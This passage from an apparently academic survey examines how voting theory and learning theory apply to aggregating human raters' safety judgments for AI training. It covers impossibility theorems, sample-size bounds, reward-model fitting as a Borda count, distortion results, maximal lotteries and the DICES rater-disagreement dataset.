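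Adding raters can avoid dictatorship in theory, but only if there are infinitely many. Peter Fishburn showed in 1970 that Arrow's conditions are compatible for an infinite population. According to Eastaugh (2023), in *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics*, Julian Blau apparently knew this by 1960 but never published a proof. Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann explained the result in 1972 by looking at the decisive groups, those whose shared preference always becomes the collective's. Under unanimity and independence, these groups form an *ultrafilter*, which means that:

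- the whole population is decisive, and the empty group isn't;
- any group that contains a decisive group is decisive;
- the overlap of two decisive groups is decisive;
- for any group, either it or everyone outside it is decisive.

On a finite panel, repeatedly taking the overlap of decisive groups must end with a dictator, as it did for the mixed policy. With infinitely many raters, the process need not end. If the raters are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, a rule can make a group decisive whenever it leaves out only finitely many raters. Each rater is then outside some decisive group, so nobody is a dictator.

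This doesn't help a developer with a finite panel, and even the world's population is finite. The rules would be unattractive even with infinitely many people. If someone divides an infinite population into a thousand groups, exactly one of them is decisive. Two can't be, because any two decisive groups must overlap and these don't. If none were, the complement of each would be decisive, and so would the overlap of all the complements, but that overlap is empty. Dividing the decisive group again gives a smaller one, and this can be repeated without end. *Differentiating Infinite Voting Populations using Ultrafilters* (2016) describes the limit of this sequence as an "invisible dictator".

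No one could run such a rule either. Eastaugh explains that Fishburn's theorem depends on ultrafilters whose existence the usual axioms of set theory cannot prove without some form of the axiom of choice. In one setting, H. Reiju Mihara showed that computing a non-dictatorial rule would be at least as hard as the halting problem, which no program can solve.

The ultrafilter argument also works for linked yes/no judgments, as *An Abstract Algebraic Logic View on Judgment Aggregation* (2016) describes. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) cites a result by Frederik Herzberg and Daniel Eckert that, under some conditions, dictatorship is unavoidable for such judgments even with infinitely many people.

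### Learning a policy from sampled labels

*Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) combines voting with statistical learning theory to determine how well a policy chosen from a finite sample of labels represents the population on prompts that nobody labelled.

In this framework, society faces a possibly infinite set of *issues*, each with a fixed number of outcomes. For harm labels, an issue is a prompt and the outcomes are "answer" and "refuse". A *salience distribution* gives each issue a probability that represents its importance. To collect a label, the developer draws a prompt from this distribution and a person at random from the population, then records that person's judgment. The sample S lists these judgments with their prompts. The developer also fixes a *candidate class* of policies, such as all those a particular neural network could implement. The aggregation rule must pick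 a policy from this class using only S.

Qiu's version of majority voting picks the candidate that matches the most labels in the sample. With a single prompt, this is ordinary majority voting. With many prompts, it can overrule a unanimous vote. If every candidate treats the two Python prompts alike, the one that appears more often in the sample determines how the model treats both, even if raters are unanimous about the other. Qiu therefore uses a weaker form of unanimity. If two candidates differ on only one prompt, and the whole population agrees about that prompt, the rule should almost never choose the candidate that contradicts them.

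The same method handles linked criteria if the candidate class contains only judgments that fit the written policy. The candidate that matches the most labels also disagrees with the fewest, so Qiu's majority vote then becomes the distance-based rule, with each question weighted by its salience.

Qiu measures success by a policy's *population utility*, the chance that a randomly drawn person agrees with the policy on a randomly drawn prompt. The main result for yes/no questions is that a sample is large enough if

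|S| ≥ (c/ε²) · VC · (log VC + log 1/ε + log 1/δ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's rate of agreement with the sample is then within ε of its rate of agreement with the population. When this holds, the population rate of the policy chosen by majority vote is at most 2ε below that of the best candidate. The chosen policy's population rate is at most ε below its sample rate, its sample rate is at least as high as the best candidate's, and the best candidate's sample rate is at most ε below its population rate.

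VC is the *Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension* of the candidate class, a measure of its flexibility. It is the size of the largest set of prompts on which the class contains every possible pattern of answers and refusals. If each candidate refuses every prompt at or above its own severity threshold, the dimension is 1, because any single prompt is answered by some candidates and refused by others, but no candidate refuses a prompt of severity 4 and answers one of severity 6. If candidates instead apply a threshold to a weighted sum of *d* features, the dimension is typically *d* + 1. If the class contains every possible policy on infinitely many prompts, the dimension is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

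Qiu doesn't specify the constant *c*, so the formula can't tell a developer how many labels to buy. It does show how the requirement grows (using natural logarithms):

| VC dimension | ε | δ | Labels required, as a multiple of *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 5.8 million |
| 2,000 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 12.2 million |
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 0.01 | 24.3 million |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 7.6 million |

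Doubling the VC dimension roughly doubles the required sample size, while halving the permitted error roughly quadruples it. Raising the confidence level increases it only slightly. The formula doesn't include the number of possible prompts, so an unlimited set of prompts doesn't prevent good average performance as long as the candidate class is simple enough.

That condition is a problem for large neural networks, whose VC dimension usually grows at least in proportion to the number of parameters. For a VC dimension of one billion, with the ε and δ of the table's first row, the formula gives about 11 trillion times *c* labels. Large networks often generalize well from far fewer examples. The bound is the number of labels that is enough in the worst case, so fewer may be enough in other cases.

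The guarantee also compares the chosen policy only with other candidates. If every candidate confuses the two Python prompts, the best one does too.

The theorem also assumes that prompts come from the salience distribution and that each label comes from a new, randomly drawn person. But red-teamers, who try to make the model misbehave, write unusual prompts, and labelling projects tend to rely on a limited pool of raters who each judge many prompts. A million labels from twenty people can describe those twenty accurately, but the formula would overstate how much the labels reveal about everybody else.

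### Three or more treatments

When prompts have more than two possible treatments, raters submit rankings, so matching labels is no longer well defined. Qiu replaces majority voting with *scoring mechanisms*, which score how well each candidate's ranking fits each sampled ranking and pick the candidate with the highest average score. The general guarantee for these rules requires about (c/ε²)(*m* · *N* log *N* + log 1/δ) labels for *m* prompts with *N* treatments each. This number grows with *m*, so the guarantee does not extend to an unlimited set of prompts. Qiu notes that fewer labels may be enough if the developer knows how treatments of different prompts are related.

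Impossibility also returns. Qiu's weak theorem applies when there are at least three treatments and the candidate class contains every combination of rankings, so that no prompts are tied together. No rule based on sampled labels can then satisfy all of these conditions for every population:

- **Pareto efficiency:** if two candidates differ only by swapping two treatments on one prompt, and everybody prefers the same one of those treatments, the rule avoids the candidate that ranks it lower.
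- **Independence:** if two populations differ only on one prompt, and the same share of each prefers refusal to a partial answer there, the rule ranks those two treatments the same way for both populations.
- **Convergence:** if the population isn't evenly split between two treatments, the rule settles on one order for them as the sample grows.

Each condition must hold with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast as the sample grows. Non-dictatorship isn't listed as a condition because it holds automatically. The sample doesn't identify raters, so the rule treats equally large groups alike, and no group smaller than half the population can always impose its preferences.

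Qiu's strong theorem covers candidate classes in which the ranking on one prompt can restrict the rankings on others. On a given prompt, the order "partial answer above refusal" is *privileged* if swapping the two treatments in any candidate that ranks refusal higher always gives another candidate in the class. The *privilege graph* for that prompt has an arrow from one treatment to another whenever ranking the first above the second is privileged. If the arrows form a cycle through at least three treatments, no rule satisfies Pareto efficiency together with versions of independence and convergence that apply only to pairs privileged in both directions.

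To prove this, Qiu first shows that arrows can be chained. If arrows lead from R (refusal) to P (partial answer) and from P to F (full answer), there is also an arrow from R to F. A cycle through all three treatments therefore gives arrows in both directions between every pair, so the class allows every swap. Now suppose two thirds of the population prefer R to P and the rest prefer P to R. By convergence, the rule must settle on an order. If it sides with the smaller group, an argument like the one for Arrow's theorem shows that this third of the population is decisive. Another third, with no members in common, would be equally decisive and could want the opposite, which is a contradiction. So the rule must side with the two thirds, who are then decisive for every pair. Next, suppose the population has these rankings:

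| Share | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/9 | R | P | F |
| 4/9 | F | R | P |
| 3/9 | P | F | R |

The groups in the first two rows make up the decisive two thirds, and they prefer R to P, so the collective ranking puts R above P. Wherever F falls, the ranking must put either R above F, which only 2/9 of the population want, or F above P, which only 4/9 want. Either way, a group smaller than half becomes decisive, and the same contradiction follows.

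A candidate class can avoid the cycle by restricting how the model treats related prompts. Qiu's example is a jury that must not punish a $5,000 burglary more harshly than a $50,000 one. For a content policy, the restriction could be that every candidate's first choice for a prompt about a mild drug is at least as permissive as its first choice for a prompt about a more dangerous drug. Moving a more permissive treatment up the ranking for the mild drug never breaks this restriction, but moving it down may. All the arrows for that prompt therefore point from more permissive treatments to less permissive ones. The arrows for the dangerous drug all point the other way, so neither graph contains a cycle.

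In this example, choosing the candidate that agrees with the most sampled pairwise preferences satisfies all the conditions. Independence and convergence don't apply to any pair, because no pair is privileged in both directions. In general, Qiu proves only that for every set of graphs without such a cycle, *some* candidate class with at least those arrows has a satisfactory rule. It is an open question whether every such class has one. It is also unclear how well privileged orders describe trained models, whose tendencies are rarely strict. Qiu treats the orders as an approximation for these models.

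Both theorems need at least three treatments per prompt. If the only labels are "answer" and "refuse", there can be no cycle of three, and there is no third treatment for the independence condition to exclude. Neither theorem applies in that case, and the developer can rely on the majority guarantee if the guarantee's assumptions about sampling hold. That guarantee covers only yes/no labels, so it no longer applies if the developer adds a partial answer as a third treatment.

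### Rare prompts and average guarantees

Population utility is an average over prompts, so mistakes on rare prompts barely lower it. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 asks for serious help with a biological weapon, and every rater would refuse it. A policy that answers all such prompts loses only 0.01 percentage points of agreement. With ε = 0.05, Qiu's theorem allows the chosen policy to fall ten percentage points short of the best candidate, which is a thousand times that loss.

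Lowering ε far enough to rule this out is impractical. The permitted shortfall of 2ε would have to be below 0.0001, so ε would have to be below 0.00005. In the table's first case, the formula would then require about 1.5 million times as many labels. If the dangerous requests were even rarer, at one prompt in a million, a random sample of 100,000 prompts would contain none of them about 90% of the time.

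The developer can instead change the salience distribution. Since salience represents importance as well as frequency, severe requests could make up 20% of the sample even if they are almost absent from real traffic. If the best candidate treats every prompt as the raters unanimously want, a chosen policy that falls ten percentage points short of it can be wrong on at most half of the severe requests. Half is still far too many, but a smaller ε is now practical. Limiting the error rate on those requests to 1% requires ε = 0.001, which takes about 3,200 times as many labels as ε = 0.05 in the table's first case.

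Someone has to decide how much weight severe requests get, and that decision affects the policy as much as the choice of voting rule does. Oversampling also works only for dangers the developer knows about. Attackers make this worse because they look for prompts the model handles wrongly and use them repeatedly. A kind of prompt that was rare when the developer drew the sample can become common among the people most likely to cause harm.

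A finite sample of labels can't guarantee the right treatment of *every* prompt unless the candidate class links the treatment of unlabelled prompts to that of labelled ones. If the class lets the developer change the treatment of one unlabelled prompt without changing any other, the labels provide no information about that prompt. With a severity threshold, by contrast, a policy that refuses prompts of severity 6 must also refuse those of severity 9, even if nobody labelled any. This protection depends on accurate severity scores, since a policy with its threshold at 6 will answer a request of severity 9 that is disguised well enough to score 3.

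### The claimed RLHF trilemma

In the position paper *Position*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) make a much more pessimistic claim about covering all people and all prompts. They argue that no RLHF system can at once represent diverse human values, withstand attacks and changes in use, and remain computationally feasible, which they call the Alignment Trilemma. For a global population, they claim that high standards of representation and robustness together require at least on the order of 2^d operations, where *d* is the number of dimensions of context, or about 10¹⁵ operations for *d* = 50. They also claim that current systems use 1,000 to 10,000 samples from similar annotators, while global representation would need 10 to 100 million.

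The argument makes strong assumptions. The population and the set of possible attacks both grow without limit, and the ideal policy must do as well as possible under the worst attack, which is NP-hard to find in general. Judging by the 2^d, each combination of context features may also need its own treatment. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their "complexity sketches" have not been validated empirically and use worst-case reasoning that may overstate the resources needed in particular settings. The paper states the lower bound without deriving it.

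The formal definitions don't seem strong enough to support the bound. A policy counts as representative if the learned estimate of its average value to people is within ε of the true average. For a single policy, with values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.01, a random sample of about 18,400 people is enough to achieve this with 95% confidence, however large or diverse the population. A policy counts as robust if its average value stays above a minimum under at least a share 1 − δ of randomly drawn attacks. This definition averages over attacks, but the paper defines its ideal policy by the worst attack. About 3,000 random attacks without a failure would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one in a thousand succeed.

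Finding a good policy is harder than checking one, and may be hard in itself, but the definitions don't require a good policy. If the minimum value is low enough, a model that refuses every prompt could satisfy both definitions with almost no computation. The trilemma therefore needs at least one further assumption, about how high that minimum is.

The detailed version of the bound is also hard to interpret because it divides by *n*, which elsewhere in the paper is the population size. If *n* means the same here, a larger population lowers the bound, but the text claims that serving more people raises the cost.

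It is easier to defend the narrower claim that the exponential growth in labels comes from assuming no connection between contexts. If *d* yes/no features describe a context and the model may treat every combination differently, the candidate class has a VC dimension of 2^d, and Qiu's formula also requires exponentially many labels. If the model instead applies a threshold to a weighted sum of the same features, the VC dimension is only *d* + 1, or 51 for *d* = 50. Sahoo and colleagues themselves recommend restrictions that would reduce the number of labels needed, such as protecting a core of about 30 values based on human rights and testing about 100 realistic attack scenarios.

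## Theorems on learned reward models: the voting rule hidden in training

The voting rule implicit in RLHF comes from the formula that developers minimize when they fit a reward model to raters' comparisons.

### Why fitting scores amounts to a Borda count

The usual formula comes from the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each response *y* a score s(*y*) and assumes that a rater prefers *y* to *z* with probability

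σ(s(*y*) − s(*z*)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The developer looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

Raters with different values don't share one set of scores, but the fit still produces one. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that these scores rank responses by Borda score if each response can have its own score and comparisons are plentiful. Suppose the developer draws both responses in a pair from a distribution D, and let P(*y* ≻ *z*) be the share of raters who prefer *y* to *z*. The Borda score B(*y*) is the average of P(*y* ≻ *z*) over *z* drawn from D, counting a draw of *y* itself as half a win.

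For a pair with score gap *t*, the average loss is −P log σ(*t*) − (1 − P) log(1 − σ(*t*)). Its slope is σ(*t*) − P, the predicted share minus the observed share. At the best fit, a tiny change in s(*y*) makes no difference to the total loss, so these errors must cancel across all the responses that *y* meets:

Σ D(*z*) σ(s(*y*) − s(*z*)) = Σ D(*z*) P(*y* ≻ *z*) = B(*y*), summing over *z*.

The left-hand side is the same increasing function of s(*y*) for every response, so a response has a higher fitted score exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

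The equation goes back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results, and *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) restated the ranking result for RLHF. The proof assumes that the best-fitting scores are finite. This fails if one response wins every comparison, because raising its score always improves the fit. Developers can prevent this by penalizing large scores, and *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that the fit then still ranks responses by average win rate.

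### A majority for refusal, a reward for hedging

Suppose 55% of raters rank refusal first, a partial answer second and a full answer last. The other 45% rank the partial answer first, the full answer second and refusal last. The developer samples the three responses equally often.

| Response | Preferred to refusal | Preferred to partial answer | Preferred to full answer | Borda score | Fitted score |
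|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | – | 55% | 55% | 53% | 0 |
| Partial answer | 45% | – | 100% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Full answer | 45% | 0% | – | 32% | −0.99 |

A majority of raters prefer refusal to each alternative, but the partial answer gets the highest score. The fitted scores predict that 63% of raters prefer the partial answer to refusal, but only 45% do. The scores match each response's average win rate but get every individual comparison wrong.

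A response that beats every other head to head is a *Condorcet winner*, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure to select it among the known weaknesses that RLHF inherits from Borda. Whether it is a failure here depends on how much the cautious 55% of raters value the partial answer, which can't be determined from their rankings. Nobody ranks the partial answer last, while 45% rank refusal last. Suppose every rater values their first choice at 1 and their last at 0. The partial answer then has the higher average value if the cautious raters value it at more than about 0.18. If they value it at less than that because they think it gives away nearly as much as a full answer, refusal has the higher average value.

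The language model is next trained on these scores, which can turn a modest lead in score into near certainty. Training also penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. In the ideal case, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times e^(*ks*), where *s* is its score and *k* grows as the penalty weakens. If the starting model gives each of the three responses a third of the time, the partial answer's probability rises to 55% when *k* = 1 and 93% when *k* = 5.

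Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same link to Borda scores. The Stanford chapter warns that the link may not hold exactly in practice, because developers may oversample some kinds of responses and different groups of raters may judge different pairs.

The voting rule changes if the developer collects several labels for each pair and keeps only the majority's choice before fitting. Halpern and colleagues describe this as common practice. A response's win rate against each alternative is then 0 or 1, so the fit ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, which is the *Copeland rule*. In the example, refusal wins two contests, the partial answer one and the full answer none, so the model learns to refuse. The Copeland rule always ranks a Condorcet winner first, but it treats a 55–45 split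 the same as unanimous agreement. In a three-way majority cycle, it gives all three responses the same score.

### Paraphrases that change the winner

The partial answer leads in the example because it always beats the full answer. By the Borda formula, it stays ahead of refusal only while full answers make up more than 10% of the sampled responses. Suppose the developer adds eight paraphrases of the refusal, and raters are evenly split between any two versions. Full answers are now one in eleven responses, or 9%, and refusal takes the lead. Adding eight paraphrases of the partial answer instead has the same effect, so a response can lose because the sample contains more versions of it.

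Language models produce many versions of the same answer, and the number of versions in the data depends on sampling and filtering. A developer can merge exact copies, but near-duplicates are harder to find. Procaccia and colleagues therefore require *robustness to approximate clones*, which means that if the developer adds a response close enough to an existing one, the two should get nearly the same score and the scores of all existing responses should barely change. They prove that the standard fit fails this requirement.

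Their remedy gives less weight to responses that have many similar ones in the data. The developer places every response in a geometric space where distance represents difference in content. A response's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response, and each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. In one of their examples, the space is a square with responses at three corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third response at (0.9, 1) changes the first two weights slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The third response and its copy share the remaining 0.42.

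Procaccia and colleagues prove that this weighted fit is robust to approximate clones if raters' preferences change gradually with distance. They also ran a small test with descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and played three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under the standard fit, romance had the highest average score before the researchers added near-duplicates, and art had the highest afterward. The weighted scores barely changed. They present the test as an illustration, and it doesn't estimate how often near-duplicates cause trouble in real data.

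The weights also depend on how the developer measures similarity, so the choice of space can decide the result even though the number of paraphrases no longer does. In the refusal example, the partial answer wins if each of the three kinds of response occupies a third of the space, but refusal wins if full answers occupy only 5% of it. The assumption that preferences change gradually is also doubtful for harmful content. Two sets of instructions for a chemical synthesis may differ only in one temperature, and so lie very close together in most text-based spaces, even though only one of them works.

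### Unanimous preferences that training reverses

If every rater prefers response *y* to response *z*, and each rater's ranking is consistent, then every rater also prefers *y* to anything they rank below *z*. So *y* has a higher Borda score than *z*, and a model fitted with a separate score for each response also scores *y* above *z*. A real reward model computes its scores from shared parameters, so it can't set each one freely.

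The simplest case is a *linear reward*, which describes each response by a list of numbers called features, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. The weights are the shared parameters. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, use one rater and three responses to explain how a linear reward can go wrong. In a numerical version of their example, the rater gives the first feature a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 1. The developer fits two weights whose squares must sum to 1.

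| Response | First feature | Second feature | Rater's own score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The only rater prefers C to B, but the fitted reward ranks B above C. The rater's weights, scaled to meet the limit, would rank all three responses correctly, with a total loss of 1.68. The fitted weights, about 1.00 and 0.06, have a loss of only 1.34. Two of the three comparisons involve A, which differs from the others mainly on the first feature, so a large weight on that feature raises the predicted probability of the rater's choice in both. B and C differ so little that ranking them wrongly barely increases the loss. Hollender and Kraiczy compare the limit on the weights to a budget, most of which goes to comparisons that are common or between very different responses.

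When raters disagree, the fit needs no explicit limit on the weights. If some prefer *y* to *z* and others prefer *z* to *y*, a large reward gap in either direction raises the loss, so the disagreement keeps the weights small. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) uses this to prove that fitting a linear reward can violate unanimity. Its example has three responses that two groups of raters rank in opposite orders, plus a near-copy of each. Both groups prefer the third response's copy to the original, but the large differences among the first three responses mostly determine the weights, which rank the original above the copy. The theorem covers a broad family of convex loss functions, including the Bradley–Terry loss.

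Ge and colleagues show that taking majority labels first can restore *pairwise majority consistency*, which requires the reward to reproduce the majority's ranking whenever one exists and a linear reward can express it. But they prove that any linear rule that uses only majority labels violates unanimity on some profile. Their own rule is limited to rankings that a linear reward can produce and that respect every unanimous comparison. At least one such ranking always exists, because they assume that a linear reward can express each rater's own ranking. The rule gives first place to the response with the highest Copeland score among those that these rankings allow to be first, then fills each later place in the same way. It satisfies both conditions, but it replaces the loss function that developers normally minimize.

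Hollender and Kraiczy show that unanimity can also fail with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer, a fixed width of at least two and suitably bounded parameters. Two features and three raters are enough in both cases. Their counterexample for polynomials of degree *d* uses *d*(*d* + 1) + 2 responses, which is 4 for a linear reward and 112 for degree 10. Because they tailor each example to the reward class, the theorem shows that each of these classes can fail on some data, but not that a large reward model will fail on ordinary data. A class flexible enough to give every labelled response its own score would respect unanimity on those responses.

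Hollender and Kraiczy also find a case in which ordinary training with a linear reward respects unanimity, even for pairs that nobody labelled. The differences between compared responses must point equally often in every direction and have equal length. Majority consistency can still fail under these conditions. No real dataset meets them, but the result suggests that developers could reduce violations of unanimity by choosing or reweighting comparisons.

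Hundreds of raters rarely all agree on a pair, so these failures matter more when a developer treats a few written principles as the voters, as Hollender and Kraiczy do. A response could then be less helpful and more toxic than another and still receive the higher reward.

### How much preference strength the labels lose

A rater's choice between two responses shows which one the rater prefers, but not by how much. If each rater makes one comparison and they split 50–50 between refusing and answering, the data are the same whether all the raters are nearly indifferent or half strongly prefer refusing and half strongly prefer answering.

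Because raters' choices are noisy, how often they pick one response over another partly reveals how strongly they prefer it. Suppose each rater values every response between 0 and 1, and prefers *y* to *z* with probability σ(η(u(*y*) − u(*z*))), where u is that rater's utility and η measures how sharply choices track it. With η = 10, a utility gap of 0.1 gives the better response a 73% chance, while any gap above 0.5 gives it more than 99%, so moderate and extreme preferences look almost the same. *Distributional Preference Learning* explains that Borda scores therefore tend to give extreme utilities too little weight. In its example, the fitted model undervalues information on Pell Grants, which help pay for college in the US, even though a low-income minority of students cares a great deal about it.

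Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by *distortion*, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility a method delivers. They prove that when each rater makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about η/2, even with unlimited raters.

The proof uses a small minority with strong preferences. Take η = 10 and suppose 4.8% of raters, perhaps nurses, value a detailed answer about drug doses at 1 and every other response at 0. The remaining 95.2% value the detailed answer at 0 and every other response at 0.01. The minority almost always chooses the detailed answer, while the majority chooses against it only slightly more often than not. The two effects cancel, so every comparison splits 50–50 and a method can only guess from the labels which response is the detailed answer. With many responses,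 it will almost always guess wrong, even though the detailed answer's average utility is 0.048, five times the 0.0095 of any other response.

When η is large, reward fitting without the penalty for leaving the starting model has a distortion of at least about η and at most on the order of η². Gölz and colleagues also study *Nash learning from human feedback*, which trains a model to do well in head-to-head comparisons instead of maximizing a score. Its distortion is about η/2, and no method has a better guarantee. For η = 10, Nash learning has a distortion of about 5, while the upper bound for reward fitting is 25. For η = 1, raters' choices are noisy enough to reveal much more about how strong their preferences are, and the best possible guarantee is a distortion of 1.08.

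These are worst cases over all possible populations, and reward fitting may do much better on typical ones. It can also do much worse when the penalty is included again. Gölz and colleagues construct an example in which most comparisons involve a popular response that the starting model almost never produces. The scores of the other two responses then depend almost entirely on how each compares with the popular one. A tiny, enthusiastic minority can give one of them the higher score even though the other is far better on average. The penalty keeps the model from moving to the popular response, so training selects the worse of the other two, and the distortion grows exponentially with η.

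*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) traces this exponential loss to the mismatch between the responses raters compare and those the starting model produces. If the two distributions match and the developer caps extreme rewards, the distortion is on the order of η, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. A developer can therefore avoid the worst result by having raters compare the starting model's own responses. This doesn't recover the lost intensity in the nurses example, where Nash learning also fails.

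### What a second comparison adds

Suppose each rater chooses between refusing and answering on two closely related prompts. If all the raters are indifferent and choose at random, each rater's two choices match about half the time. If half the raters strongly favor refusal and half strongly favor an answer, with a utility gap of 0.5 and η = 10, the choices match about 99% of the time. Both populations split about evenly on a single comparison, but a second comparison from each rater can distinguish them. The calculation assumes that each rater's two choices are independent given the rater's utilities. Asking the same question twice would be a poor test, since a rater may repeat the first choice.

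Halpern and colleagues report more generally that, under certain conditions on raters' preferences, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify how types of rater are distributed in the population. The developer can then pursue goals other than average utility. For example, a developer who cares about fairness might prefer a response that gives every rater a utility of 2 to one that gives half of them 3 and half 1, although the averages are equal. The time raters take to choose, or their choices among three responses instead of two, can also indicate how strong their preferences are.

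The extra information helps only if the aggregation rule uses it. Standard reward fitting pools the comparisons without recording which ones came from the same rater, so it treats a rater's second comparison as just another label. Gölz and colleagues prove that the lower bound of about η/2 still holds with two or more comparisons per rater for any rule that gives little probability to a response that loses to every other by majority. Both Borda and Nash learning have this property. A response that loses to every other may still matter a great deal to a small minority, even though giving it little probability seems reasonable.

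### Choosing by lottery

Nash learning is based on a voting rule called *maximal lotteries*, which chooses a lottery (a probability for each response) instead of a single winner. The *margin* of response *y* over response *z* is the share of raters who prefer *y* minus the share who prefer *z*. A lottery is maximal if its expected margin against every response is zero or more. At least one such lottery always exists.

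Consider the three treatments that formed a majority cycle earlier, with these shares of raters:

| Share | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Refusal | Partial answer | Full answer |
| 35% | Partial answer | Full answer | Refusal |
| 25% | Full answer | Refusal | Partial answer |

Refusal beats the partial answer 65–35, a margin of 0.3. The partial answer beats the full answer 75–25, a margin of 0.5, and the full answer beats refusal 60–40, a margin of 0.2. In a three-way cycle, the maximal lottery gives each response a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. The model should therefore refuse 50% of the time, give a partial answer 20% and give a full answer 30%. The lottery's expected margin against refusal is 0.2 × (−0.3) + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0, and it is also zero against the other two responses. The partial answer is the Borda winner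 but has the smallest share in the lottery.

Nash learning applies the same idea to whole policies. The developer trains a model to predict which of two responses raters would prefer, then trains the language model against versions of itself until, ideally, no other policy's responses are preferred to its own more than half the time. With a single prompt and no penalty, the result is a maximal lottery.

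This property gives a quick proof of the distortion bound. Let U be average utility, and let ℓ = (σ(η) − ½)/η, the average slope of σ between 0 and η. Since σ is steepest at zero, where its slope is ¼, the share of raters who prefer *x* to *y* exceeds one half by at most η(U(*x*)/4 − ℓU(*y*)). A maximal lottery wins at least half its comparisons with the best response, so U(lottery)/4 is at least ℓU(best). The best response therefore has at most 1/(4ℓ) times the lottery's average utility, which is about η/2 times for large η. The proof for Borda uses a similar step twice, which squares the factor.

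Exact duplicates also don't affect maximal lotteries, although Halpern and colleagues note that near-duplicates can, however similar they are. Nash learning still depends on a model that predicts preferences from shared parameters, so it may predict preferences wrongly for pairs that nobody labelled.

The obvious objection is that a safety policy should not refuse at random, because two users who send the same request may get different treatment, and a user who is refused can try again. If each attempt has a 30% chance of getting a full answer, five attempts have an 83% chance of getting at least one. The developer could fix the random choice for each prompt, but a determined user would then rephrase the request, so the lottery offers little protection if a full answer is dangerous.

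Defenders can reply that the maximal lottery randomizes only when no response beats all the others. In the first example, refusal beats both alternatives, so the lottery always selects it. In the cycle above, always refusing would go against the 60% of raters who prefer a full answer to a refusal.

The reply is convincing for three broad treatments, if cycles among them are rare. It is weaker for the many responses a language model can write, since cycles become more likely as options multiply. Many of those cycles may be harmless, because choosing at random between two polite refusals puts nobody at risk. Lotteries that mix refusals with dangerous answers are risky, but a developer can prevent them by removing the full answer from the options for severe prompts before the vote. In the example, only refusal and the partial answer would remain, and refusal would win 65–35 without a lottery.

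## Measurements of how raters disagree about harm

The impossibility theorems show that a rule can fail on some profile of judgments. How often it fails on real labels depends on how raters disagree, especially whether they make mistakes or apply different standards, and whether they agree about which prompts are worse. Three labels per item are too few to show much of this. If 60% of a pool of raters would call a response unsafe, the majority of a random three-person panel will call it safe 35% of the time, compared with about 1% for a panel of 123. A few datasets now have enough ratings per item to show how raters disagree.

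### DICES and the policies behind its labels

DICES, which Lora Aroyo and colleagues released in 2023, is an early dataset for measuring how raters disagree about harm. One version contains 350 conversations in which users tried to draw harmful replies from a language model. The same 123 people rated every conversation, giving 43,050 ratings. They judged whether the model's replies were safe, regardless of what the user had written. The dataset also includes each rater's demographic details and a reference label from safety experts.

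Oesterling and colleagues used these labels to infer the policy each rater was applying. Asking raters to explain themselves is expensive, and people often give reasons that played no part in their decision. The researchers instead listed features a conversation can have, such as the user asking for advice or the model asking a follow-up question, and used a language model to mark which ones each conversation had. They then fitted a set of rules to each rater's labels. Each rule consists of one or more features. Under the fitted policy, a conversation is unsafe if it has every feature in at least one rule, and safe otherwise.

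To find where a rater departed from the official standard, the researchers fitted rules to the experts' labels in the same way and looked for rules that appeared only in the rater's set. Some raters had misunderstood the task and marked conversations as unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even when the model had replied safely. Others objected when the model changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had labelled such replies safe, but the policy was unclear about how to treat them.

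The method shows where raters differ, but a person still has to decide why. The rule "unsafe if the model changes the subject" looks the same whether the rater was guessing what a vague instruction meant or firmly believes that a chatbot should challenge false claims.

The fitted rules are also approximate. Oesterling and colleagues tested the method on labels from five language models. On content about drugs and weapons, it correctly predicted 71% to 83% of a model's labels, depending on the model and the type of fit. Any two of the models disagreed on only 10% to 20% of samples, so prediction errors are about as common as the disagreements the method should explain, or more common. The method did better on an easier test, in which the researchers told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, and the fitted policies correctly showed the difference.

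The same comparison can be made between demographic groups, using each group's majority labels. The rules for millennials, but not those for older raters, flagged a conversation in which a user claimed that the Earth is flat and the model replied kindly before changing the subject to Mount Everest. College-educated raters flagged a conversation in which the model suggested tea for a cough, which could be read as medical advice, while raters with a high-school education or less called it safe. These are single examples, and Oesterling and colleagues do not claim that group membership causes these differences. For most groups, they also find rules that identify conversations the group considers unsafe but the overall majority considers safe.

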